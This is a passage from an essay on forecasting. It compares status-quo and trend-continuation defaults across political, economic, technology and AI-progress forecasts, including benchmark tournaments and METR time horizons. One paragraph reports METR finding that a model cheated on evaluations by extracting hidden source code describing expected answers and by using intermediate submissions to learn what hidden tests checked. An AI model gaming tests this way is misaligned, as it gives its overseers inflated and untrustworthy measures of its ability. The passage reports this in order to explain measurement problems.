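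Some hedgehogs defended themselves by saying that the questions covered too short a period, and that irreversible trends would eventually prove them right. Collins answers that their ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading. That is a good objection to trends that people infer from a theory, but a weaker one to a trend that someone has measured, since people with opposing theories can read the same number off a chart.

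Collins relates an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who said that Tetlock asked hard questions and supplied sensible answers to choose from, and that easy questions would have given the experts a better chance of beating random guessing. This objection doesn't explain why the experts lost to extrapolation, which was tested on the same questions. In *Judging Judgment*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) warns that statistical projection does poorly at fundamental breaks from the past, particularly when decision-makers face high stakes.

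### Borders and nuclear weapons after 25 years

Most of Tetlock's questions resolved within five years, but a few looked much further ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored the forecasts on these after the last questions resolved in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also estimated how likely various borders were to change through war, negotiation or secession.

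The researchers chose only plausible candidates, leaving out countries such as Iceland and Fiji. Even so, only 12% of the nuclear questions (5 of 42) and 23% of the border questions (9 of 40) ended in change after 25 years. India, Pakistan and North Korea accounted for all five nuclear changes. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have been right about most of the questions.

The study compared people's forecasts with two rules. One gave every change a probability of zero, and the other used the actual frequency of such changes in that period. The second rule had an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the score for always forecasting zero equals the frequency of change, which was 0.119 for nuclear status and 0.225 for borders after 25 years. Forecasting the true frequency lowers these scores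 to 0.105 and 0.174.

The people did better than that, as their average scores over all three periods show.

| Forecaster | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Overall frequency of change, applied to every question | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both rules by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, but specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders, so the tendency to expect too much change depends on the subject.

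The samples included only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round every probability to the nearest tenth, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The result is modest evidence that people who know a subject can improve on the status-quo default, even over decades.

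The study also illustrates a risk in judging forecasters by a period when the event they forecast didn't happen. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had been used, and 25 years without an attack can't settle which group had the better estimate.

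### National growth and business data

Economic data allow a more direct test of trends, because researchers can check whether a country's recent growth rate persisted. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, examined spells of national growth above 6% a year per person. The median spell lasted nine years, after which growth typically fell close to the world average of about 2%. China's spell was the longest, at more than three decades, and Taiwan's lasted almost as long.

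A country's growth in one decade is a weak guide to its growth in the next. An earlier paper by Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers (1993), *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, put the correlation at only 0.1 to 0.3. With an average of 2% and a correlation of 0.3, the best forecast for a country that has been growing by 10% a year is:

2% + 0.3 × (10% − 2%) = 4.4%

China's income per person grew by about 10% a year in the decade to 2013 and by 5% to 6% a year in the following decade, according to official figures. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been more than four percentage points too high, and one based on the formula would have been off by about one point. A forecast of no growth would have been further off than either.

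Forecasting competitions point to a similar compromise. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie introduced the damped trend, in which growth gradually fades. The largest test came from the M4 competition, in which researchers withheld the latest part of 100,000 data series, mostly from business, economics and demography, and scored forecasts of the missing values. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report these average percentage errors in *The M4 Competition*:

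| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No change, adjusted for the seasons | 13.6% |
| Undamped trend | 13.8% |
| Damped trend | 12.7% |

The undamped trend did slightly worse than assuming no change, although it added a constant amount each period rather than a constant percentage. Damping it cut the error by about 8%. The forecasts were short, at most six years for yearly data and 18 months for monthly data. Many of the series also had no strong trend, so the results are a poor guide to quantities that have grown steeply and smoothly for a long time.

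### The falling cost of technologies

The trend default has its best record in technology. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available in a past year and comparing it with what happened.

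"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (Nagy et al., 2013) compares six formulas for forecasting the cost of a technology. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. This is the trend default. Another, proposed by the engineer Theodore Wright in 1936, has cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 with each year of the forecast, so doubling the horizon roughly quadrupled the logarithmic error.

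The two laws were hard to tell apart because production also tended to grow exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by about 7% a year, and both laws fit. If the industry stops growing, only Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly. The trend default worked well partly because production was growing steadily too.

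J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it falls at a steady average rate with a random disturbance each year. They estimated the rate from about five years of data, made forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and repeated this across 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is:

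error = K × √(h + h²/m)

K is the typical size of the yearly disturbance, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years used to estimate the rate. Inside the root, the h term comes from future disturbances. The h²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate, which accumulates every year and makes up most of the error in long forecasts. Farmer and Lafond also had to allow for disturbances that carry over from one year to the next, which make the errors larger.

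For example, suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year, with yearly disturbances of about 10%, and a forecaster has five years of data. The table gives the factor by which each default's forecast would typically be off.

| Years ahead | Trend forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 7.8 |

The choice of default hardly matters for next year's cost, but it matters a great deal after ten years. In the same model, the trend forecast has the smaller typical error at every horizon if the true growth rate is larger than K/√m. With disturbances of 10% (K) and five years of data (m), that threshold is about 4.5% a year. Below it, a forecaster is mostly extrapolating noise and would do better to assume no change. These results assume that the underlying rate stays constant, which it does not in national economies.

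### Solar panels, births, chips and aircraft

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) solar power forecasts are a famous example of excessive caution. Scott Alexander ranks them second in his Astral Codex Ten list of trends that forecasters wrongly expected to bend. The IEA's 2010 *World Energy Outlook* implied about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2024. Actual capacity passed that level around the beginning of 2015 and reached roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024, about eleven times the implied figure.

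Year after year, the IEA's main scenarios showed annual solar installations staying roughly flat. This applies the status-quo default to the amount added each year, so total capacity still rises in a straight line. The agency says its scenarios show where given policies would lead and are not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

Simple extrapolation would also have been wrong, but by less. Solar capacity grew by about 40% a year between 2000 and 2010, from a little over 1 gigawatt to about 40. Growth at that rate until 2024 would have brought it to about 4,500 gigawatts, more than twice the true figure. Growth slowed to about 27% a year after 2014, so Alexander's claim that solar power grew at the same rate every year is too strong. A damped trend would have come closer than either default.

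The third example on Alexander's list is the United Nations (UN), whose projections kept showing falling birth rates levelling off while actual rates kept falling. In its 2010 projections, the UN assumed that fertility in countries with very low rates would eventually rise back towards 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population stable. South Korea's rate instead fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. Alexander acknowledges that the decline may have ended, since the rate rose to 0.75 in 2024.

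Moore's law lasted much longer than its many critics expected. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he slowed this to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 chip had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly one every two years. In the 1980s many engineers thought that printing chips with light would stop working at features of about one micrometre, but it kept working far below that.

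A closely related trend, in clock speed, did stop. Intel's fastest processors went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to about 3 gigahertz in 2002, doubling in speed roughly every 20 months. Around 2004 the chips became too hot to run much faster. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors had reached about 6 gigahertz, only one more doubling. Someone extrapolating computer progress in 2002 would have been right if they chose transistor counts and wrong if they chose clock speed.

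Alexander himself gives the airspeed record as an example of a curve that flattened. The official record rose from 41 kilometres an hour in 1906 to 3,530 in 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane set the record that still stands. It doubled about every 11 years on average over that period. Another 50 years at that rate would put the record at about 85,000 kilometres an hour, roughly twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Alexander attributes the plateau to the limits of the last engine technology and a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop a better one.

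Money and politics can end a trend before physical limits do. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it had about 350. Nuclear technology still worked, but plants had become expensive, electricity demand had grown more slowly than expected, and many countries had turned against nuclear power. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that experts consulted by the RAND Corporation in the 1960s expected permanent bases on the moon, but nobody has walked there since December 1972.

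### Which forecasts people remember

These cases are a poor way to estimate how often each default works. Solar power is a well-known example because official forecasts were so low, and the airspeed record is a useful one because it stopped rising. Someone who collects only the failures of one default, such as trend-based predictions of moon bases, will overrate the other. Forecasts that turned out roughly right rarely get retold. In 1958, for instance, the UN projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

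Media attention to experts adds to the problem. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock imagines a television producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who says the status quo will probably continue. The first guest makes better television, so the public hears more predictions of upheaval than experts as a whole would make, and later remembers more of them failing.

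RAND's panels made their forecasts as a set, which makes them more informative than a list of well-known mistakes. Besides lunar bases, the panels predicted an accidental nuclear war and a single cure for cancer. They missed the Internet, the rise of China and the collapse of the Soviet Union. They expected too much change in some areas and too little in others, so telling them to be bolder or more cautious in general would not have helped much.

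Large samples also have selection problems. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved at a statistically significant rate. That made sense for studying how improvement continues, but a forecaster in the middle of a trend doesn't know whether the technology will end up among the 13. Researchers also find long cost records mostly for products that sold well enough for someone to track their costs. The trend default therefore probably succeeds less often among all promising technologies than in these studies.

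### When each default works

The status-quo default does best on questions about whether an event, such as a coup or a border change, will happen by a given date, because most such events are rare and have no growth rate to extrapolate. The trend default does best on quantities that people have measured repeatedly and that have grown fast compared with their yearly fluctuations. Tetlock's later forecasting team taught both habits. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes one training course that warned against overpredicting change and another that advised people to extrapolate continuous variables over time. Both courses improved accuracy, but each also taught other skills, so the gains can't be credited to this advice alone.

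Many yes-or-no questions depend on a trend. For example, "no" is not a safe default for "Will solar capacity exceed 3,000 gigawatts by 2027?" because capacity is already growing towards that level. The forecaster should first project capacity and then estimate how likely it is to pass 3,000 gigawatts in time.

The evidence favours assuming that unusually fast growth will slow, unless the trend has been steady for a long time. Fast national growth slows within a decade or so, while the cost of many technologies has kept falling at a similar pace for decades. This may be because a country's growth depends on its own politics, trade and luck, whereas a technology can draw on buyers and engineers all over the world.

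Tetlock found that on questions reaching five years ahead, hardly anyone did much better than chance, and those who did could not beat simple extrapolation. If a quantity keeps growing, the no-change forecast falls further behind it over time, but the trend forecast also becomes less reliable because the conditions behind the growth have more time to change.

A known limit can set a latest date for growth to slow. Solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. If their output kept growing by 27% a year while electricity use stayed constant, they would supply all of it by about 2035. Rising demand for electricity would push that date back, but solar power cannot keep growing at that rate for much longer than a decade. The calculation doesn't show how much sooner growth will slow, and the IEA's mistake was to expect the slowdown almost at once.

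## How the two defaults have done on AI progress

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a direct test of the two defaults on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for accurate forecasts and good arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

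The institute also scored two simple algorithms on the same questions, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either. Taking the median of all their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between the middle of the group and its top sixth. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm. Tetlock's experts had also been less accurate than simple extrapolation.

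The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that never happened, which suits the no-change forecast, or about slow-moving quantities that kept moving as before, which suits the trend forecast. Both algorithms are hard to beat on a mixed set of questions like this one, so the overall result is weak evidence about AI in particular. On the AI questions, the participants' forecasts were much too low. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

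| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A no-change forecast would have been wrong on all four, since the participants expected some progress and still expected too little.

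The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, about what they captured in 2022, so a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right. Advice to expect more change would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate ones worse.

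Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, thought his colleagues' forecasts on AI were too low because many of them suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. On this account, they were applying a base rate for AI hype. McCluskey, whom Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, said he found no way to make them look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The tournament's organisers, however, thought that the superforecasters' doubts about the danger from AI did not come mainly from expecting technical progress to slow.

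The participants also underestimated the money going into AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but according to a leak that Alexander cites, OpenAI had already spent $63 million on GPT-4. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* finds that the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 to 2030 implied spending growth of 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's default range was 34% to 91%. Over six years, the superforecasters' rates would less than double spending, while Epoch's would multiply it by between 6 and 49. Expecting spending to barely grow is a good reason to expect AI to improve slowly, so this mistake may have caused some of the others.

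Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of extinction or catastrophe by 2100. The tournament therefore can't be used to argue that participants who were right about MATH are also right about these risks.

### Benchmarks before and after ChatGPT

Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress a year earlier. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from the platform Hypermind. The median forecast for the top score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 was about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt says he and the other experts he talked to had also expected less progress than occurred.

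Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in*. The Hypermind forecasters were too low again. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. A year before the deadline, Steinhardt had warned that their median looked too low, because combining the methods behind two existing Google models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give about 74.2%. His own forecasts were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

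Steinhardt based his warning about MMLU on what developers could do with the techniques they had, rather than on either default. This gave him a minimum for the following year. A no-change forecast leaves out progress that researchers have already made but not yet combined in one model.

Some later forecasts look excellent only because people made them just before the question closed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) closed on 1 January 2025 with a median forecast of 95%, and the result was 94.8%. But the question had been open for three years, and by the last day forecasters could look up the answer or something very close to it.

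### Predictions for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, provides a better test. Around the end of 2024, 421 people submitted forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. The no-change column below gives the latest value available when the survey closed, including the scores OpenAI had just announced for its o3 model.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | No-change forecast | Median forecast | Result |
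|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
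| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the no-change forecast missed by about 30 points on average and the median forecast by about 10. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch suggests that some forecasters judged Cybench by how hard it looked and ignored the trend in scores, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

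Forecasters who extrapolated also made mistakes. The maximum scores on RE-Bench's seven tasks average 1.82, yet some people predicted a higher average score. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to rise along the steep part of an S-curve and saturate the benchmark at around 90%. The top score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

Revenue was the largest miss. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion, so a forecast of tripling was too low by a factor of about 1.6 and the no-change forecast by a factor of almost 5.

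The status-quo default did better than trend continuation only on public opinion. Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue, but the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem hardly changed.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in each of four categories. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and autonomy, and dropped the fourth category, persuasion. The median forecasts for the three increases were 60%, 30% and 65%, respectively. Their average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A no-change forecast of 0% would have scored 1, the worst possible.

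Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Epoch thinks they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else, yet their median forecast was too low for revenue and for four of the five tests, though only slightly for two of those. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected them later.

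### The 2026 panel and its own benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In February 2026 it asked them when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters had been the most doubtful about AI in 2022, but their median answer was now the earliest, at 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

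All three dates may have been too late. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up. AI systems had matched superforecasters in May on questions that depend on looking up data, and 17 entries ranked above them by July. One system also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

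Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI systems have even matched human forecasters. *Not So Fast*, its reply, points out that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Superforecasters on the panel had raised similar doubts before the result. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one of them noted that with enough entries, some system would eventually pass the human score by chance. *FutureEval spring results* reports that ten professional forecasters beat the best AI systems on 99 questions in a separate test that Metaculus ran in spring 2026.

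### AI 2027 against the calendar

"AI 2027" is unusually easy to score because it gave numerical forecasts with dates. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the forecast was published in April and 75% in August, about half the predicted gain. At the end of the year the best score was 80.9%, still below the August forecast.

Time horizons also fell behind the AI 2027 forecast. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader noted that the steeper curve on the AI 2027 chart reached four hours by the end of that year, and couldn't see how anyone would release a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon in time. Nobody did, but by March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of more than three hours, so the forecasters were only a few months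 early.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, later revised to about 75%. At 65%, a milestone the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years, and at 75% about two years and eight months. The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system also became later in 2025, moving from about 2031 to about 2033.

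In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks that four researchers spent at Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the share as about 80%.

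In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges this to be several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Davidson's 2021 estimates gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, as saying that the rapid self-improvement he had forecast would happen "in 2027 after all".

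If the finding is right, the trend default has underestimated progress at Anthropic since late 2025, because it extrapolates a rate that has since doubled. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

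### Failed calls in both directions

Commentators have repeatedly said that AI progress was stalling. In March 2022 Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the newest large models had improved less than their developers hoped. That month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text) had levelled off. Others have predicted too much too soon. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months.

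| Date | Claim | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus) | Stall | The best MATH score rose to 50% by mid-2022 and 94.8% by the end of 2024 |
| November 2024 | Bigger models are bringing smaller gains (press reports) | Stall | In December OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% |
| 2025 | Progress will plateau by the end of the year without a new architecture (the commenter on Redwood Research's blog) | Stall | The longest time horizon went from 2.3 hours in August to 5.3 in November and about 12 in February 2026 |
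| February 2026 | Growth in time horizons passed its inflection point in June 2025 (the single sigmoid of Ge, Bastani and Bastani) | Stall | A new score broke through the curve's ceiling within weeks |
| April 2024 | AI will be smarter than the smartest human within two years (Musk) | Leap | In November 2026 models still did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments |
| March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within six months (Amodei) | Leap | People still wrote most of the industry's code that September, though Amodei later claimed the figure for teams at Anthropic |
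| April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified will reach 85% by August (AI 2027) | Leap | 75% in August and 80.9% at the end of the year |

A forecast that a trend will stop at some level is proved wrong once the trend passes that level, but a predicted leap that misses its date can still arrive late. This makes it easier to forgive the optimists, perhaps too easy, since a forecast without a deadline can't be proved wrong. Sutskever's remark deserves a fairer reading than the headlines gave it, because he was describing one technique and o3's gains came from another, training models to reason.

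People remember these claims because they were wrong or bold, so counting rows doesn't tell us how often each side errs. The AI Digest survey is better evidence because Epoch scored every question in it.

### The worked example after a year

The four forecasts from METR's January 2026 figures started from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a year ago. According to a report in The Information on METR's updated test, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about nine months after Opus 4.5, so the table gives the forecasts for that date and for the full year.

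| Forecast | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Trend since 2019 | about 14 hours | about 19 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | about 24 hours | about 37 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | about 49 hours | about 93 hours |

The no-change forecast was too low by a factor of more than seven. Measured at Astra's release, the fastest trend was closest, about 20% too high. For the full year, the trend since 2023 looks almost exact, but only if no model released since September has a longer horizon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that at least two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, top Epoch's capability index. The true value for November was therefore probably above 40 hours, between the two faster trends.

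The Planned Obsolescence blogger forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The result was at or beyond the top of that range. An early-2026 post, *METR time horizons*, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year. The slowdown has not come in 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

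METR's earlier figures could not have settled any of this, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on the test it used until November. Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks that the model fails about half the time, but the strongest models were passing most of the longest ones, so the fitted curve had to extend past the data. As a simplified illustration, suppose the only long tasks are ten of 16 hours each and β in METR's formula is 0.6. A model that passes six of them has an estimated horizon of about 31 hours. Each additional pass more than doubles the estimate, to 66 hours with seven passes and 161 with eight.

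Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking. METR could count such a run as a failure or a success, and the estimated horizon depended heavily on that choice because there were so few long tasks.

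Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The longer tasks METR added in November let it measure longer time horizons, but the 40 hours and the 5.3 hours now come from different tests. METR's previous change of tasks shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, and the latest change could have moved the numbers by a similar amount in either direction. An error of that size would not make the no-change forecast accurate, but it could easily change which trend forecast came closest.

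### Limits of a five-year record

All the outcomes scored here fall between 2021 and 2026, during a single run of growth. A rule that always extends the trend will do well in such a period whether or not it is a good rule. The main measures have shown no change in trend so far, so these results don't show how badly the trend default would fail if one occurred.

The choice of tests also favours trend forecasts. Researchers usually design a new benchmark to be hard for current models, so scores start low and can mostly go up. Near the maximum score, the advantage shifts to no-change forecasts. MATH scores could hardly rise after 94.8%, so a no-change forecast was bound to do well from then on, even if AI kept improving. The final score can also be ambiguous. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI had helped to design and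 62.7% with the test's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A forecast of 80% would have been too low or too high, depending on which score counted.

A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI ability has equal units, the way each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly and still have no basis for saying that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall". The results in this section show only how well the defaults predicted scores, horizons and revenue.

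The questions also overlap, because the same advances in language models drove all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament. The specialists gave all four higher probabilities than the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the results about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is only about 2.5, the specialists' 24.6% divided by the superforecasters' 9.7%. The true ratio lies somewhere in between, so it favours the specialists, but nobody can say very precisely by how much.

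More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists' forecast by a ratio of 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.09 to 1.

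## Whether growing capability means a changed world

A forecaster can extend the trend in AI test scores and still expect everyday life to change slowly. This combines the trend-continuation default for what AI systems can do with the status-quo default for how most people live and work. The two are compatible because test scores measure AI systems on their own, while changing everyday life also requires people to build products, buy them and reorganise their work around them.

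### The case for slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the mixed position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations then change their staffing, rules and routines to benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster research doesn't remove the later delays.

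Electrification is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power spread with little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. AI faces similar delays. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies couldn't safely let them learn from mistakes on public roads.

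Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI capability to stall. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) called this a misunderstanding, since they expect slow effects even if capability keeps growing rapidly. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025. Someone can therefore accept every time horizon METR has published and still agree with them. Testing their view requires data on use, output and jobs, because no chart of capability can prove it wrong.

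They also argue that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" was, in their words, "eerily accurate" on the technical side but mostly wrong about the direction of the technology's social effects, as he has conceded.

Even on this view, the eventual change could be very large. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do. The objection is fair, and it shows that the mixed position applies the status-quo default only to the coming years.

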